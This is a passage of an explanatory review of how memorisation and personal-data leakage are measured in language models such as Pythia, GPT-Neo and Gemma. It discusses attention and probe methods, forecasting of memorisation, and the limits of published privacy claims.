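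They report the results as AUROC, which here is the probability that a random patient with a diagnosis scores higher than a random patient without it. When each patient gets only a yes or a no, ties count as half, and AUROC is the average of the share of patients with the diagnosis who get a yes and the share of patients without it who get a no.

With visit details in the prompt, AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. The counts below are reconstructed from the published figures and match them:

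| Diagnosis | Patients with it whose notes said so | Patients without it whose notes wrongly said they had it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 58 of 64 | 1 of 12 | 0.91 |
| HIV | 31 of 49 | 0 of 13 | 0.82 |

These calculations include only notes that clearly stated whether the patient had the diagnosis. The full test group contained 200 patients for each diagnosis, of whom about 101 had had an abortion and 91 had HIV. The model therefore revealed the diagnosis of about 57% of the abortion patients and 34% of those with HIV. These shares are lower than the AUROC figures might suggest, but they are still a serious leak from the contents of an appointment reminder.

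Positive statements were very reliable in this test, with 58 of 59 correct for abortion and all 31 correct for HIV. They would be less reliable for an attacker who tried people at random. Almost half of the HIV test group had the condition, compared with about 1% of the patients in the training data, so even a low rate of false alarms would wrongly identify many people as having HIV. The 13 patients in the comparison are too few to establish how low that rate is.

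The model was less successful with the other diagnoses. AUROC was 0.78 for bipolar disorder, 0.68 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.67 for anxiety and 0.58 for depression.

A low count of exact matches can't show that a model is safe, because a search for exact copies can miss these disclosures. "She is HIV positive" is much shorter than 30 tokens, so it would not count as a match by itself even if the model copied it exactly. A paraphrase such as "she takes medicine to suppress the virus" would not match at any length. GPT-5 could count both as disclosures. The researchers don't report how many disclosures were paraphrases, and most of the generated notes contained a copied region somewhere.

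More copying also didn't mean more accurate diagnoses. When the prompt included the reason for the visit and the history of the illness, the model copied an average of 85.6% of each generated note, the highest share for any prompt. AUROC was 0.89 for abortion and 0.75 for HIV, slightly lower than with visit details alone. The groups were not identical, because the researchers excluded patients whose excerpts gave away the diagnosis. Even so, copying and disclosure evidently need to be measured separately.

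In a check of 300 generated notes, a person disagreed with 19 of the 51 positive decisions GPT-5 had made about disclosure. Fifteen of those 19 were based only on symptoms, such as low mood taken as evidence of depression. The researchers reviewed 1,084 positive decisions of this kind by hand and changed 890 to negative. The published results include these corrections, but anyone who reused the method without the manual review would count far too many disclosures.

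### Comparison with patients outside the training data

A model might guess a diagnosis correctly without having memorised anything about the patient, for example by using age and sex to estimate who is likely to have had an abortion. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore compared patients in the training data with similar patients whose notes they had left out of it.

For each diagnosis, they chose 100 patients with it and 100 without it from the training data, and the same numbers from outside the training data. They matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes, and later corrected some of the diagnoses by hand. If the model were only guessing from the prompt, it should do about as well for patients in the training data as for those outside it.

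With only public information in the prompt, average AUROC was the same for patients inside and outside the training data. Adding a name produced a difference of 0.020, and adding medicines as well raised it to 0.024. With visit details, the average difference rose to 0.223. For abortion, the difference was 0.29, and AUROC for patients outside the training data was only about 0.62. For HIV, the difference was 0.32, and AUROC for patients outside the training data was only about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

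This is strong evidence of memorisation, although the matching was imperfect. Among patients with HIV, the ratio of men to women differed noticeably between those inside and outside the training data. The researchers also didn't match patients by doctor or practice, both of which were in the prompt. A model could learn from other patients' notes that a practice treats many people with HIV, and use that to make a better guess.

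The comparison resembles counterfactual memorisation, but it uses different patients instead of a second model, so it takes much less compute. It also detects a memorised fact in any wording. However, it gives an average for a group, so it can't show whether the model memorised a particular patient's diagnosis or guessed it.

The size of the leak may also be specific to this model. The researchers trained it on the notes three times. Its loss on the training notes kept falling, but its loss on unseen patients' notes rose from 0.409 after the first pass to 0.447 after the third, which is a sign of overfitting. A model trained for only one pass might have leaked less, but the published results cover only the version trained three times.

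## Signs inside the model: attention patterns and activation probes

When a model's weights are public, researchers can record what happens inside it while it produces a string. If this activity differs between strings the model has memorised and strings it can guess, the difference could help researchers tell them apart without a second model or a matched group of patients.

### Attention weights

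A model such as Pythia processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which works on each token separately. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the head's output.

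For a 64-token string, an attention head's weights form a triangular grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. In "item 41, item 42, item 43", a head that links each "item" to the previous one produces a diagonal line. A line break often produces a vertical bar, because many later tokens give it a high weight.

### Classifying the grids

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether recitation, reconstruction and recollection look different in these grids. They ran 64-token strings from the Pile, some extractable and some not, through the Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Each string consisted of a 32-token prefix and its continuation. The largest model has 36 layers of 40 heads, so it produces 1,440 grids per string. The researchers reduced these to 36, one per layer, by taking either the highest or the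 average weight at each position.

They then trained convolutional neural networks, a type of classifier common in image recognition, to label each string from its grids. These networks can recognise a pattern anywhere in an image, which helps because a repeated phrase can begin anywhere in a string. For each set of categories, they used 4,000 strings per category for training and 2,000 for testing. If the classifiers could recover the labels, the categories had to correspond to some visible difference in attention.

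They scored each category by its F1:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is precision, and R is the share of the category's strings that the classifier finds. The researchers ranked each scheme by its lowest F1 across categories, so that good results on easy categories could not offset a bad result on a hard one.

The next table shows how the classifiers labelled the strings under Prashanth and colleagues' scheme. The percentages come from the published counts.

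| True category | Labelled non-memorised | Labelled recitation | Labelled reconstruction | Labelled recollection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-memorised | 84.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 12.9% |
| Recitation | 1.9% | 76.9% | 4.3% | 16.9% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.2% | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| Recollection | 6.2% | 9.5% | 17.6% | 66.7% |

Recollection had the lowest F1, 64.7%, but the classifiers still found two-thirds of the recollected strings, when random guessing would have found a quarter. The grids therefore contain some information about recollection, even though it is not clearly separated from the other categories.

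### The rule for guessed strings

Dentan and colleagues compared 54 schemes and recommend one with three categories. A string that fails the 32-token test is non-memorised. An extractable string is a "guess" if it meets at least one of these conditions, and "recall" otherwise:

- It follows one of Prashanth and colleagues' repeating or incrementing templates.
- Its prefix and continuation have a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.5.
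- Its prefix and continuation have a ROUGE-3 score of at least 0.5.

ROUGE scores measure how much two texts overlap. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. ROUGE-3 counts the runs of three words that they share. The researchers used the F1 version of both, so for ROUGE-L the score is

ROUGE-L = 2 × length of the longest shared sequence / (words in prefix + words in continuation)

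Take this invented pair, which is shorter than a real test string:

- Prefix: "Ines Calloway came in on Monday and tested negative for hepatitis at the clinic."
- Continuation: "Odalys Wrenfield came in on Friday and tested positive for hepatitis at the clinic."

Each sentence has 14 words, and they share ten in the same order, so ROUGE-L is 20/28, or 0.71. If a model reproduced the continuation, the rule would classify the output as a guess. But the prefix doesn't contain the four words that differ (the patient's first name and surname, the day and the test result). The model could copy the rest of the sentence from the prefix, but it could hardly infer that the next patient was Odalys Wrenfield.

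The rule therefore measures how much of a continuation repeats the prefix. Calling the continuation a "guess" implies that a model could produce it without having trained on it, which Dentan and colleagues did not check. One of their published examples of a guess is part of a build file for the software project Kubernetes, in which each line repeats a long path but ends in a different folder. The model could copy the path from the line above, but it needed some information about the project to supply the next folder.

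### How much better the new scheme is

| Scheme | Categories | Lowest F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-memorised, recitation, reconstruction, recollection | 4 | 64.7% | 79.6% |
| Non-memorised, up to 50 copies, code, everything else | 4 | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Non-memorised, more than five copies, everything else | 3 | 80.8% | 85.1% |
| Non-memorised, template, everything else | 3 | 87.7% | 90.7% |
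| Non-memorised, guess, recall | 3 | 89.0% | 89.9% |

The new scheme scores 89.0% and the old one 64.7%, partly because three categories are easier to tell apart than four. Dentan and colleagues adjust for this by rescaling the scores so that random guessing gets 0% and perfect labelling gets 100%. The new scheme then scores 83.6%, and the same calculation gives the old one about 53%. Rescaling doesn't completely remove the advantage of having fewer categories, because merging two categories that a classifier confuses will raise its score whatever happens inside the language model.

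Most of the improvement comes from dropping the duplicate count. A scheme that keeps the old template rule and puts every other extractable string into one category already reaches a lowest F1 of 87.7%. Adding the two ROUGE conditions raises that by only 1.3 points and slightly lowers the average. The choice of 0.5 as the boundary also makes little difference. When both ROUGE thresholds were varied together, every value from 0.5 to 0.9 gave a lowest F1 between 87.9% and 89.2%.

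Part of the high score also comes from how the test defines its labels. The "guess" label depends on ROUGE conditions that measure repetition between prefix and continuation, which appears in the grids as diagonal lines. A classifier can therefore recover the label by detecting repeated text, whether or not the model used the repetition to produce the continuation. Non-memorised strings can contain repetition too, and the classifiers labelled 6% of all non-memorised strings as guesses.

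### Low layers and last layers

Dentan and colleagues also traced which parts of the grids led to each label. They calculated which positions pushed a classifier towards the right category but not towards the others, and multiplied the result by the string's attention weights.

In the 12-billion-parameter model, the evidence for "guess" peaked at layer 6. It formed diagonal lines between the continuation and the prefix, as one would expect if the model were copying. The evidence for "recall" was strongest in the last layer and lay just below the grid's main diagonal, where each token draws on the few tokens before it. For non-memorised strings, the middle layers mattered most.

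The pattern for recalled strings fits an experiment by Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. While a Pythia model was reproducing a memorised passage, they replaced its internal state at one prefix token with the state from an unrelated text, and checked whether the next token changed. Some tokens depended on the prefix in this way, while the model produced the others by ordinary prediction from the words just before them. So a reproduced string may contain a few memorised tokens with predictable ones in between. In a search for personal data, it matters whether the memorised tokens are the surname or the words "came in on".

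The layer results show what the classifiers relied on, which is only indirect evidence about Pythia. A researcher could test Pythia directly by switching off attention in the low layers and checking whether guessed strings fail more often than recalled ones. Dentan and colleagues suggest such experiments as future work. Their analysis leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which may hold much of what a model has memorised.

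### Strings with few copies

Private details are often rare, so it matters whether a model can memorise text it has trained on only a few times. Dentan and colleagues suggest that memorisation from five copies or fewer may be an illusion, because the recollected strings have no distinct attention pattern. They would divide these strings between the other two categories.

Their classifiers can't settle this, because two strings can produce similar grids even if the model needed five copies to memorise one and a thousand to memorise the other. Dentan and colleagues say that attention looks much the same for a random planted string as for a licence repeated 1,000 times, but they planted no strings themselves, and all their extractable strings came from the released list.

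Huang, Yang and Potts provide more direct evidence. They tested 5,000 sequences on the 6.9-billion-parameter model and found that 94% of the memorised ones occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples, or about 29 times over the whole of Pythia's training. They then read the remaining 6% and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Share | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard text whose variable part is usually in the prompt |
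| Variation | 21% | Text with other versions that differ in spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | Number series and repetitions |
| Composition | 8% | Common patterns that the prompt shows how to combine |

They conclude that these strings either had more copies than an exact search could find or were not memorised at all. In the second case, a checkpoint saved before the string appeared in training could already produce it.

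They also inserted 16 passages published after the Pile was compiled into the training of the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, using each passage once and starting from the checkpoint at step 80,000. They trained for 200 steps and measured the longest stretch each model could reproduce from any of a large set of prompts. With 128 examples in each training batch, the larger model reproduced 12 tokens on average at its best, compared with about five when the tokens were shuffled. The stretches became shorter as the batches grew, and Pythia's own batches held 1,024 examples.

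The setup probably favoured memorisation, which strengthens the result. The researchers put the passage in the first batch after resetting the optimiser, the part of the training program that decides how far each step moves the weights. They note elsewhere in the paper that a reset gives the first few batches an unduly large effect.

The experiment makes it very unlikely that these models could memorise an arbitrary 32-token string from one copy. It is weaker evidence about short details, since a phone number can take up as few as five tokens. Hubble's average results also suggest that one copy has little effect on a model, but there could be a few exceptions that don't show up in an average.

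By contrast, *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare or unique sequences among the factors that can raise measured memorisation, and Duan and colleagues recovered complex strings that, by their count, Pythia had trained on once. But any of these strings that had other versions in the Pile would belong in the "variation" row above.

### How rare strings behave during training

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that rare and duplicated strings behave differently. The researchers studied 32 recited and 32 recollected strings for each of several Pythia models, mainly the one-billion-parameter model. They added two control groups of 32 strings each, with similar duplicate counts, which the model could not reproduce. They excluded code and strings with internal repetition.

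An alignment score, calculated at each checkpoint, compares two directions in which the model's weights could move. The first is the direction that would make a string easier to predict, and the second is the direction in which a training step on that string, or on some other text, would move them. The score is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

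For a training step on the string itself, alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited strings, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for controls. Training on other text worked against the recited strings from early on but had almost no effect on the recollected ones. The researchers suggest that a model needs repeated copies of a recited string because other training keeps overwriting it, while a recollected string survives without repeated copies.

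The choice of strings could produce some of this contrast. A rare string that other training overwrites will not be extractable at the end, so the recollected group will tend to contain only rare strings that other training did not affect. The results may therefore explain why a few rare strings remain extractable without showing that rare strings in general are safe from being overwritten.

Another of the paper's findings supports the sceptics. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the model already predicted the recollected strings better than the controls. If five copies of a string are scattered at random through training, the chance that any of them appears that early is about 3%. The model therefore can't have learned most of these strings from exact copies by then. More likely, they were easier to predict from the start, or the training data contained other versions of them.

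The researchers also failed to reproduce 10% to 20% of the strings they drew from the released list, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Such a difference can change a single token, which is enough to fail the 32-token test.

Whether the memorisation of rare strings is an illusion also depends on whether "rare" describes the whole string or the detail inside it, because a string with a low duplicate count can contain a detail that appears often. Suppose that 40 newsletters give Tamsin Orrell's number, each in a different sentence. Every 32-token string that contains the number then appears only once, although the model has trained on the number 40 times. Huang, Yang and Potts would be right that the model did not memorise any of these strings from a single exposure, but it could still give out the number.

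### A memorisation head and the text behind it

The choice of strings can also affect claims about where a model stores what it has memorised. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M. They tested 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens and found 442 for which the model reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly from the first 50. Several analyses pointed to one low-layer attention head that gave most of its weight to rare tokens.

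Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the memorised paragraphs were code. Code has a strict, repetitive syntax, so they argue that the head may mainly help the model continue regular text, as the low layers seem to do for guessed strings. If so, the finding would not apply to memorised prose, let alone to a phone number in meeting minutes.

This is a good reason for caution, but a sample that is half code doesn't prove the head works only on code. Stoehr and colleagues' examples of tokens with a strong effect include "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", which look more like prose or web boilerplate. In one paragraph, replacing "email" with a random token made the model's first error come 45 tokens earlier, even though the word was about 20 tokens before the start of the continuation.

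*Don't Forget!* excluded code from its sample and found that disabling a single attention head could stop Pythia models with up to a billion parameters from reproducing the memorised strings. So code alone probably doesn't explain Stoehr and colleagues' result, at least in small models. The test doesn't show that the head stores the text, though, because the model may need the head only to retrieve text stored elsewhere.

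### Starting and continuing a memorised passage

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the connections that GPT-Neo 125M uses when it reproduces a passage. They collected 4,047 memorised passages from the Pile's Wikipedia text and shortened each prompt until the model stopped reproducing the memorised continuation. Shortening the prompts identified the token at which the model either began to recite or wrote something else.

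They then looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a task. To find it, they swapped internal values between pairs of similar prompts and measured how the next token changed. A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, could control whether the model started a memorised passage, and a circuit of 14 connections could control whether it continued. The larger circuit also worked for continuing a passage, but the smaller one did not work reliably for starting one.

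Disrupting the 14 connections also sharply reduced memorisation in other kinds of text. The share of memorised tokens that the model predicted correctly fell from 77.6% to 10.2% on GitHub code and from 86.4% to 20.5% on the Enron emails. Using the circuits to cause memorisation was much less successful. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the circuits may stop recitation just by promoting other tokens, in which case studying them would explain little about how the model retrieves a particular text.

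The circuits also depended heavily on the pairs of prompts, and they stopped working when the researchers replaced the internal values with zeros or averages instead. The printed pairs come mostly from short biographies of athletes, and in many of them the token that determines whether the model recites or writes something new is a full stop, "who", "in" or "at". The experiment can show how the model starts reciting a standard biography, but it does not test how the model then retrieves a birthday or a home address.

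### Activation probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a token. In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) trained probes on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognise memorised tokens.

Slonski began with 100 texts that the model predicted with very high confidence, such as famous speeches, Bible passages, poems and licences, and paired each with a similar text that the model had not memorised. Slonski compared the activations on 10,000 tokens and found individual neurons that separated the two groups, one with 99% accuracy. Slonski then used one of these neurons to label two million tokens of general text, half as memorised and half as not memorised, and trained the probes on those labels.

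The probes reached 99.9% accuracy, but this figure measures how often they matched the labels supplied by the neuron. If the neuron mislabelled a kind of text, the probes would have learned the same mistake and the score would not show it. Better evidence is that accuracy was also close to 100% on a smaller set in which the memorised and non-memorised texts were of the same kinds, although that set also consisted of the sort of text Slonski had started from.

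A separate probe for repetition is useful for the question of cues. It detects when the model is copying from earlier in the prompt, even if the copy is not exact, as when a web address repeats the title of a page. Slonski tested both probes on memorised speeches, with and without five copies of the speech in the prompt. The scores below are from layer 15, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Prompt | Memorisation probe | Repetition probe |
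|---|---|---|
| The speech alone | 98.6 | 2.5 |
| Five rewordings first | 47.2 | 44.6 |
| Five exact copies first | 40.8 | 100.0 |

The model had memorised the speech in all three cases, but the memorisation score fell by more than half when the prompt allowed copying. So a probe may show whether recall or copying is more active for a given prompt, but a low score doesn't mean that the model would fail to reproduce the text if it couldn't copy from the prompt.

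Nearby text can also distort the probe's score. When Slonski put five memorised speeches before an unfamiliar one, the first tokens of the unfamiliar speech scored 25.1 at layer 15, compared with 0 without them. The effect usually disappeared after about 20 tokens, but it could still raise the score of an email address just after a memorised licence.

Slonski also read 1,000 sequences that the probe classed as memorised although the model predicted them badly on average. About 18% were calls to action or disclaimers, which Slonski considers false alarms. Another 79% were mostly memorised but contained a few tokens that the model predicted badly, often because a website had used the same page for many entities and changed only the name and details. Slonski counts these as correct detections, but for privacy the label "memorised" is most misleading here, because it applies to the boilerplate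 and not to the name.

To reduce such errors, Slonski trained another probe on labels that also depended on how well the model predicted each token:

label = (1 − min(loss, 2) / 2)²

A memorised token is labelled 1 if its loss is 0, 0.25 if its loss is 1, and 0 if its loss is 2 or more. The average score of misclassified tokens fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while that of correctly detected tokens fell from 0.94 to 0.82. A probe of this kind could score the name separately from the page around it, whereas a single label for the whole string covers both.

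None of these signals measures whether text is sensitive, since a licence and a private phone number can both look memorised. Slonski's starting texts were also nearly all public and well known, so the results don't show how the probes would perform on contact details. Hubble's planted biographies would make a good test of this.

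## What the sorting does to claims about Pythia

Most published claims about Pythia's memorisation rest on the 32-token test, which doesn't distinguish a licence paragraph from a phone number. Four common claims each need evidence that the test alone doesn't provide: that Pythia memorises a certain number of strings, that it leaks personal data, that developers can forecast what a model will memorise, and that newer models memorise less.

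### The claim that Pythia memorises 2.4 million strings

This figure is 1.62% of 146 million, the number of sequences in Pythia's training data. It depends heavily on how the tester divides the text. Biderman and colleagues tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,049-token sequence. If the rest of the text is similar, the same model and the same rate would give very different totals for other divisions:

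| 64-token windows tested in each sequence | Windows in total | Extractable at 1.62% |
|---|---|---|
| The first one only | 146 million | 2.4 million |
| All 32 that fit without overlapping | 4.7 billion | 76 million |
| All 1,986, one starting at every possible token | 290 billion | 4.7 billion |

The rate is therefore more informative than the total. But it is still based on training sequences, so the same licence paragraph counts again each time it falls at the start of a sequence. About 84% of the strings that the deduplicated 12B model reproduced have more than five copies, so there could be far fewer different texts than reproduced sequences.

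A claim also needs to specify the training data. The 2.4 million strings come from the model trained on the standard Pile. For the model trained on the deduplicated Pile, the counts from Prashanth and colleagues add up to about 1.87 million, or 21% fewer. Biderman and colleagues call the reduction slight, and suggest that training on the smaller dataset one and a half times may have offset some of the benefit of deduplication. Because half of the data was repeated, the 1.87 million may also count some text twice.

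A tester can estimate how many of these strings are merely predictable by running the test on similar text that the model was not trained on. But Cooper and colleagues point out that greedy decoding gives only a match or a failure, so the tester has to accept whatever false-positive rate results. With a test based on probabilities, the tester can raise the threshold to reduce that rate.

If Pythia could complete even 0.1% of comparable unseen strings, predictability alone would produce about 146,000 matches on a list this long. To measure the actual rate, researchers would need text newer than the Pile with the same mix of code, emails and web pages.

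### The claim that Pythia leaks personal data

Two different percentages could support this claim: the share of extractable strings that contain personal data, and the share of personal data that is extractable. They can be far apart, because personal data makes up a small part of the training text. In this invented example, a tester checks a million strings, of which a thousand contain personal data:

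| | Extractable | Not extractable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains personal data | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Contains none | 19,800 | 979,200 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Most of the text the model has memorised is boilerplate, as only 200 of the 20,000 extractable strings (1%) contain personal data. But the model also reproduces 200 of the 1,000 strings that contain personal data (20%).

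Bayes' rule connects the two percentages:

share of personal data that is extractable = (share of extractable strings with personal data × overall extraction rate) / share of all strings with personal data

In the example, this is 1% × 2% / 0.1% = 20%. The conversion works only if all the numbers come from the same test on the same strings.

A developer reviewing a list of extracted text needs to know how much of it is personal. Someone whose phone number is in the training data cares more about the chance that the model will reproduce it, and a low share of personal data in the list doesn't mean that chance is low.

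Leybzon's thesis comes closest to giving these figures for Pythia. Contact information made up 0.57% of the memorised strings and 0.45% of the random sample, so the model reproduced such strings about 1.3 times as often as the average string. If it reproduced 2% of all strings, it would have reproduced under 3% of those with contact information. Subramani and colleagues found that the 6.9B model reproduced 19.6% of email addresses. Leybzon's percentages are based on very few strings, but much of the gap between the two results probably comes from differences between the tests.

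### Why multiplying the published figures doesn't work

Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million real email addresses. Multiplying this by 19.6% does not give a valid estimate of how many Pythia leaks, because the result, 2.5 million, is more than the total number of extractable strings in the first row of the table of windows, and that total includes all the licences and code.

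The researchers drew detections separately from five kinds of source (a stratified sample), so the results need weighting before they describe the whole collection, and the published rate of 19.6% is unweighted. Suppose that 90% of addresses are in a source where the model reproduces 10% of them, and the rest are in one where it reproduces 40%. A sample with equal numbers from each would give a rate of 25%, although the true rate is 13%. The published rate is also based on 42 hits among 214 addresses, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 15% to 25%.

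A model that gets the address right and then departs from the original text fails the 32-token test but passes Subramani and colleagues' test, which also uses up to 80 tokens of context instead of 32. When the researchers tried prompts of 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens, similarity scores rose with prompt length.

The 12.6 million figure counts occurrences. A programmer's address that appears in 3,000 licence headers counts 3,000 times, so even a correct multiplication wouldn't give the number of people affected.

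Researchers could replace this arithmetic with a single experiment. They would run the same detector over the continuations in the released list and over a random sample of continuations from the same tested positions, then check both sets of detections by hand, which would be most of the work. Combined with the overall extraction rate, the results would give both percentages.

### Whether the text reaches ordinary users

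The word "leak" suggests that the model gives information to someone who didn't already have it. Both Pythia tests prompt the model with a passage from its training data, which an ordinary user is unlikely to type.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how much difference this makes. They tested three open models, including OLMo 3 32B, and searched the models' full training data for every output. They prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of training documents, with everyday sentences, and with sentences from similar sources outside the training data. They also let the models write with no prompt or from a single common word.

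The longest stretch that an output shared with the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens after the training prefixes and 13 to 18 after the ordinary sentences. Complete copies of at least 50 tokens made up 0.14% to 0.52% of outputs after training prefixes, but at most 0.03% after ordinary sentences.

In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, however, the models reproduced about as much training text, or more, with no prompt as they did when given prefixes from the training data. Most of the unprompted text was duplicated licences, code and templates. A user who asks for nothing in particular may therefore get a lot of memorised text with little personal data in it, but this is a guess because the study didn't count personal data.

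Barmina and colleagues summarise the comparison with the score p / (p + c), where p is the amount reproduced without a training prefix and c is the amount reproduced with one. For OLMo 3, their measure of near-exact copying was 0.025 with no prompt and 0.009 with training prefixes, which gives a score of 0.74. A score above 0.5 means that a test using only training prefixes would understate what the model reproduces unprompted. Because the score is relative, a model that copies almost nothing can still score 0.74.

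### The claim that developers can forecast memorisation

Biderman and colleagues imagine an engineer who is about to train a large model and wants to know whether it will memorise a few harmful strings. The engineer could train a smaller model on the same data, or pause the large model's training early, and run the 32-token test. If the smaller or partly trained model reproduces a string, the engineer predicts that the finished model will too.

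Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised strings that the engineer predicted. It matters more than precision because a missed string ends up in the finished model, which takes more compute to train, while a false alarm only wastes a model that took little compute.

These are the results for predicting what the 12B model memorises. The compute figures use the usual approximation that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations.

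| Prediction based on | Share of the 12B model's training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 1.4B model | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 12B model after 23 million sequences | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 2.8B model | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 6.9B model | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B model after 85 million sequences | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12B model after 126 million sequences | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

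A prediction that a string will be memorised is nearly always right, but a prediction that it won't be gives little assurance. The 6.9B model takes more than half as much compute to train as the largest model, yet it misses a fifth of the memorised strings, or about 485,000. When the researchers required a match twice as long, recall fell for every smaller model, including from 55.4% to 49.7% for the 1.4B model. Biderman and colleagues advise against relying on small models to predict memorisation. An earlier draft of their paper reported much higher recall for partly trained models because of an error in the analysis code.

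For engineers who still want to predict what a model will memorise, "Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models" recommends training the smallest model that uses up the compute budget without exceeding the final run's number of tokens, once that budget is more than about 1% of the full run's compute. It also suggests putting the harmful strings early in training, so that a warning comes sooner. This relies on an earlier finding that a string's position in Pythia's training doesn't affect whether the model memorises it. In the Hubble experiments, however, memorisation of passages inserted only in the first quarter of training had apparently faded by the end. Moving a string earlier could therefore change whether the final model memorises it, which is what the engineer is trying to predict.

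### What the forecasts mean for private strings

Recall figures for all extractable strings mostly describe text with many copies. The engineer's harmful strings may have only one.

Prashanth and colleagues' counts put a limit on how well the method can work for recollected strings, which have at most five copies and don't fit their two templates. A small model can flag only the strings that it reproduces itself. The 70M model reproduces 18,468 recollected strings and the 12B model 249,733, so the small model can predict at most 7% of them. The same calculation for the other deduplicated models gives these limits:

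| Model | Recall for all strings | Highest possible recall for recollected strings |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 21.8% | 7% |
| 410M | 42.2% | 30% |
| 1B | 53.1% | 42% |
| 1.4B | 53.5% | 44% |
| 2.8B | 67.5% | 65% |
| 6.9B | 80.7% | 84% |

The limits are approximate because the two papers imply totals that differ by up to about 4%. They still show that small models predict recollected strings less well than the headline recall suggests.

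For the 6.9B model, the range is very wide. Its precision was 89.1%, so about 183,000 of its 1.68 million predictions were wrong. If all those errors were on recollected strings, only about 27,000 of its 210,314 predictions in that category would be right, and recall would be 11%. That extreme is unlikely, but only a separate calculation for each category could rule it out.

Recollected strings are also an imperfect substitute for private ones, so an engineer worried about personal data would need to label the strings that contain it, then calculate recall for those strings alone.

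### The claim that newer models memorise less

For its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind sampled text from across the training data, gave the models 50 tokens at a time and checked whether they reproduced the next 50. It called an output exactly memorised if every token matched, and approximately memorised if the output was within an edit distance of 10%, which allows up to five token changes.

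According to the Gemma 3 Technical Report, the Gemma 3 models memorise long text at a much lower rate than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. The report gives the rates only on a logarithmic chart, without exact figures. Approximate memorisation was roughly 24 times as common as exact memorisation. The 4B, 12B and 27B models had similar rates, and the 1B model had a lower rate.

The developers then scanned the memorised outputs with Google's Sensitive Data Protection service. It uses broad rules and ignores context, so it produces many false alarms. They counted anything it flagged, at any severity, and found no personal data in the memorised outputs of any Gemma 3 model. They conclude that the rate of personal data in these outputs is below their detection threshold.

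This result concerns the share of extractable text that contains personal data, not the share of personal data in the training set that is extractable. In the invented example above, the first figure was 1% and the second was 20%.

The strength of the result also depends on how many outputs the developers scanned, which they don't report. If 3% of outputs really contained personal data, a scan of 100 would still flag nothing about one time in twenty. The same would be true of a scan of 10,000 if the share were 0.03%. A detector prone to false alarms would normally flag something in a large collection of text, so a clean scan may mean that there were few memorised outputs to check. It could also be clean because Google removed certain personal information before training.

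Approximate matches are harder to interpret when assessing privacy. Gemma's tokeniser makes every digit a separate token, so changing five tokens can alter half of a ten-digit phone number. A page may therefore still count as memorised even if the model reproduces it with the wrong number.

Google has continued to filter its training data to remove certain personal information and reduce the risk of recitation, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Filtering should help, but it can miss personal data that follows no pattern, so a description of the filters can't replace a measured rate.

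### What a general sample can miss

*VaultGemma* (2025) applies the Gemma 3 test to a 1B model that Google trained with differential privacy. The test used about a million samples spread across the training sources and detected no memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model had some.

If a simple random sample of a million stretches of training text produces no hits, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million. The training set had 13 trillion tokens, or about 130 billion stretches of 100 tokens, so up to 390,000 stretches could be extractable.

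The privacy guarantee is also weaker for repeated text. Adding or removing one 1,024-token sequence can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a tiny allowance. Google treats each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate unit, so the limit rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for five copies. For Tamsin Orrell's number, which appears in 40 newsletters, the limit would be e⁸⁰, which gives no practical protection.

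In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on text where they expected its privacy guarantee to be weak. They took 15,000 strings from a benchmark based on the Pile, and 14,460 remained after conversion to VaultGemma's tokens. By their description, each string occurs at least five times in the Pile, has only one continuation there and isn't trivially repetitive. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the continuations exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model with a similar training recipe, and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B.

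The benchmark's strings were chosen because an earlier model could reproduce them, so the 7.6% is compatible with Google's zero and isn't an estimate for training text in general. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data and didn't test comparable unseen strings. The duplicates are also in some doubt, since Tiwari and colleagues describe strings from what seems to be the same benchmark as occurring only once in the Pile.

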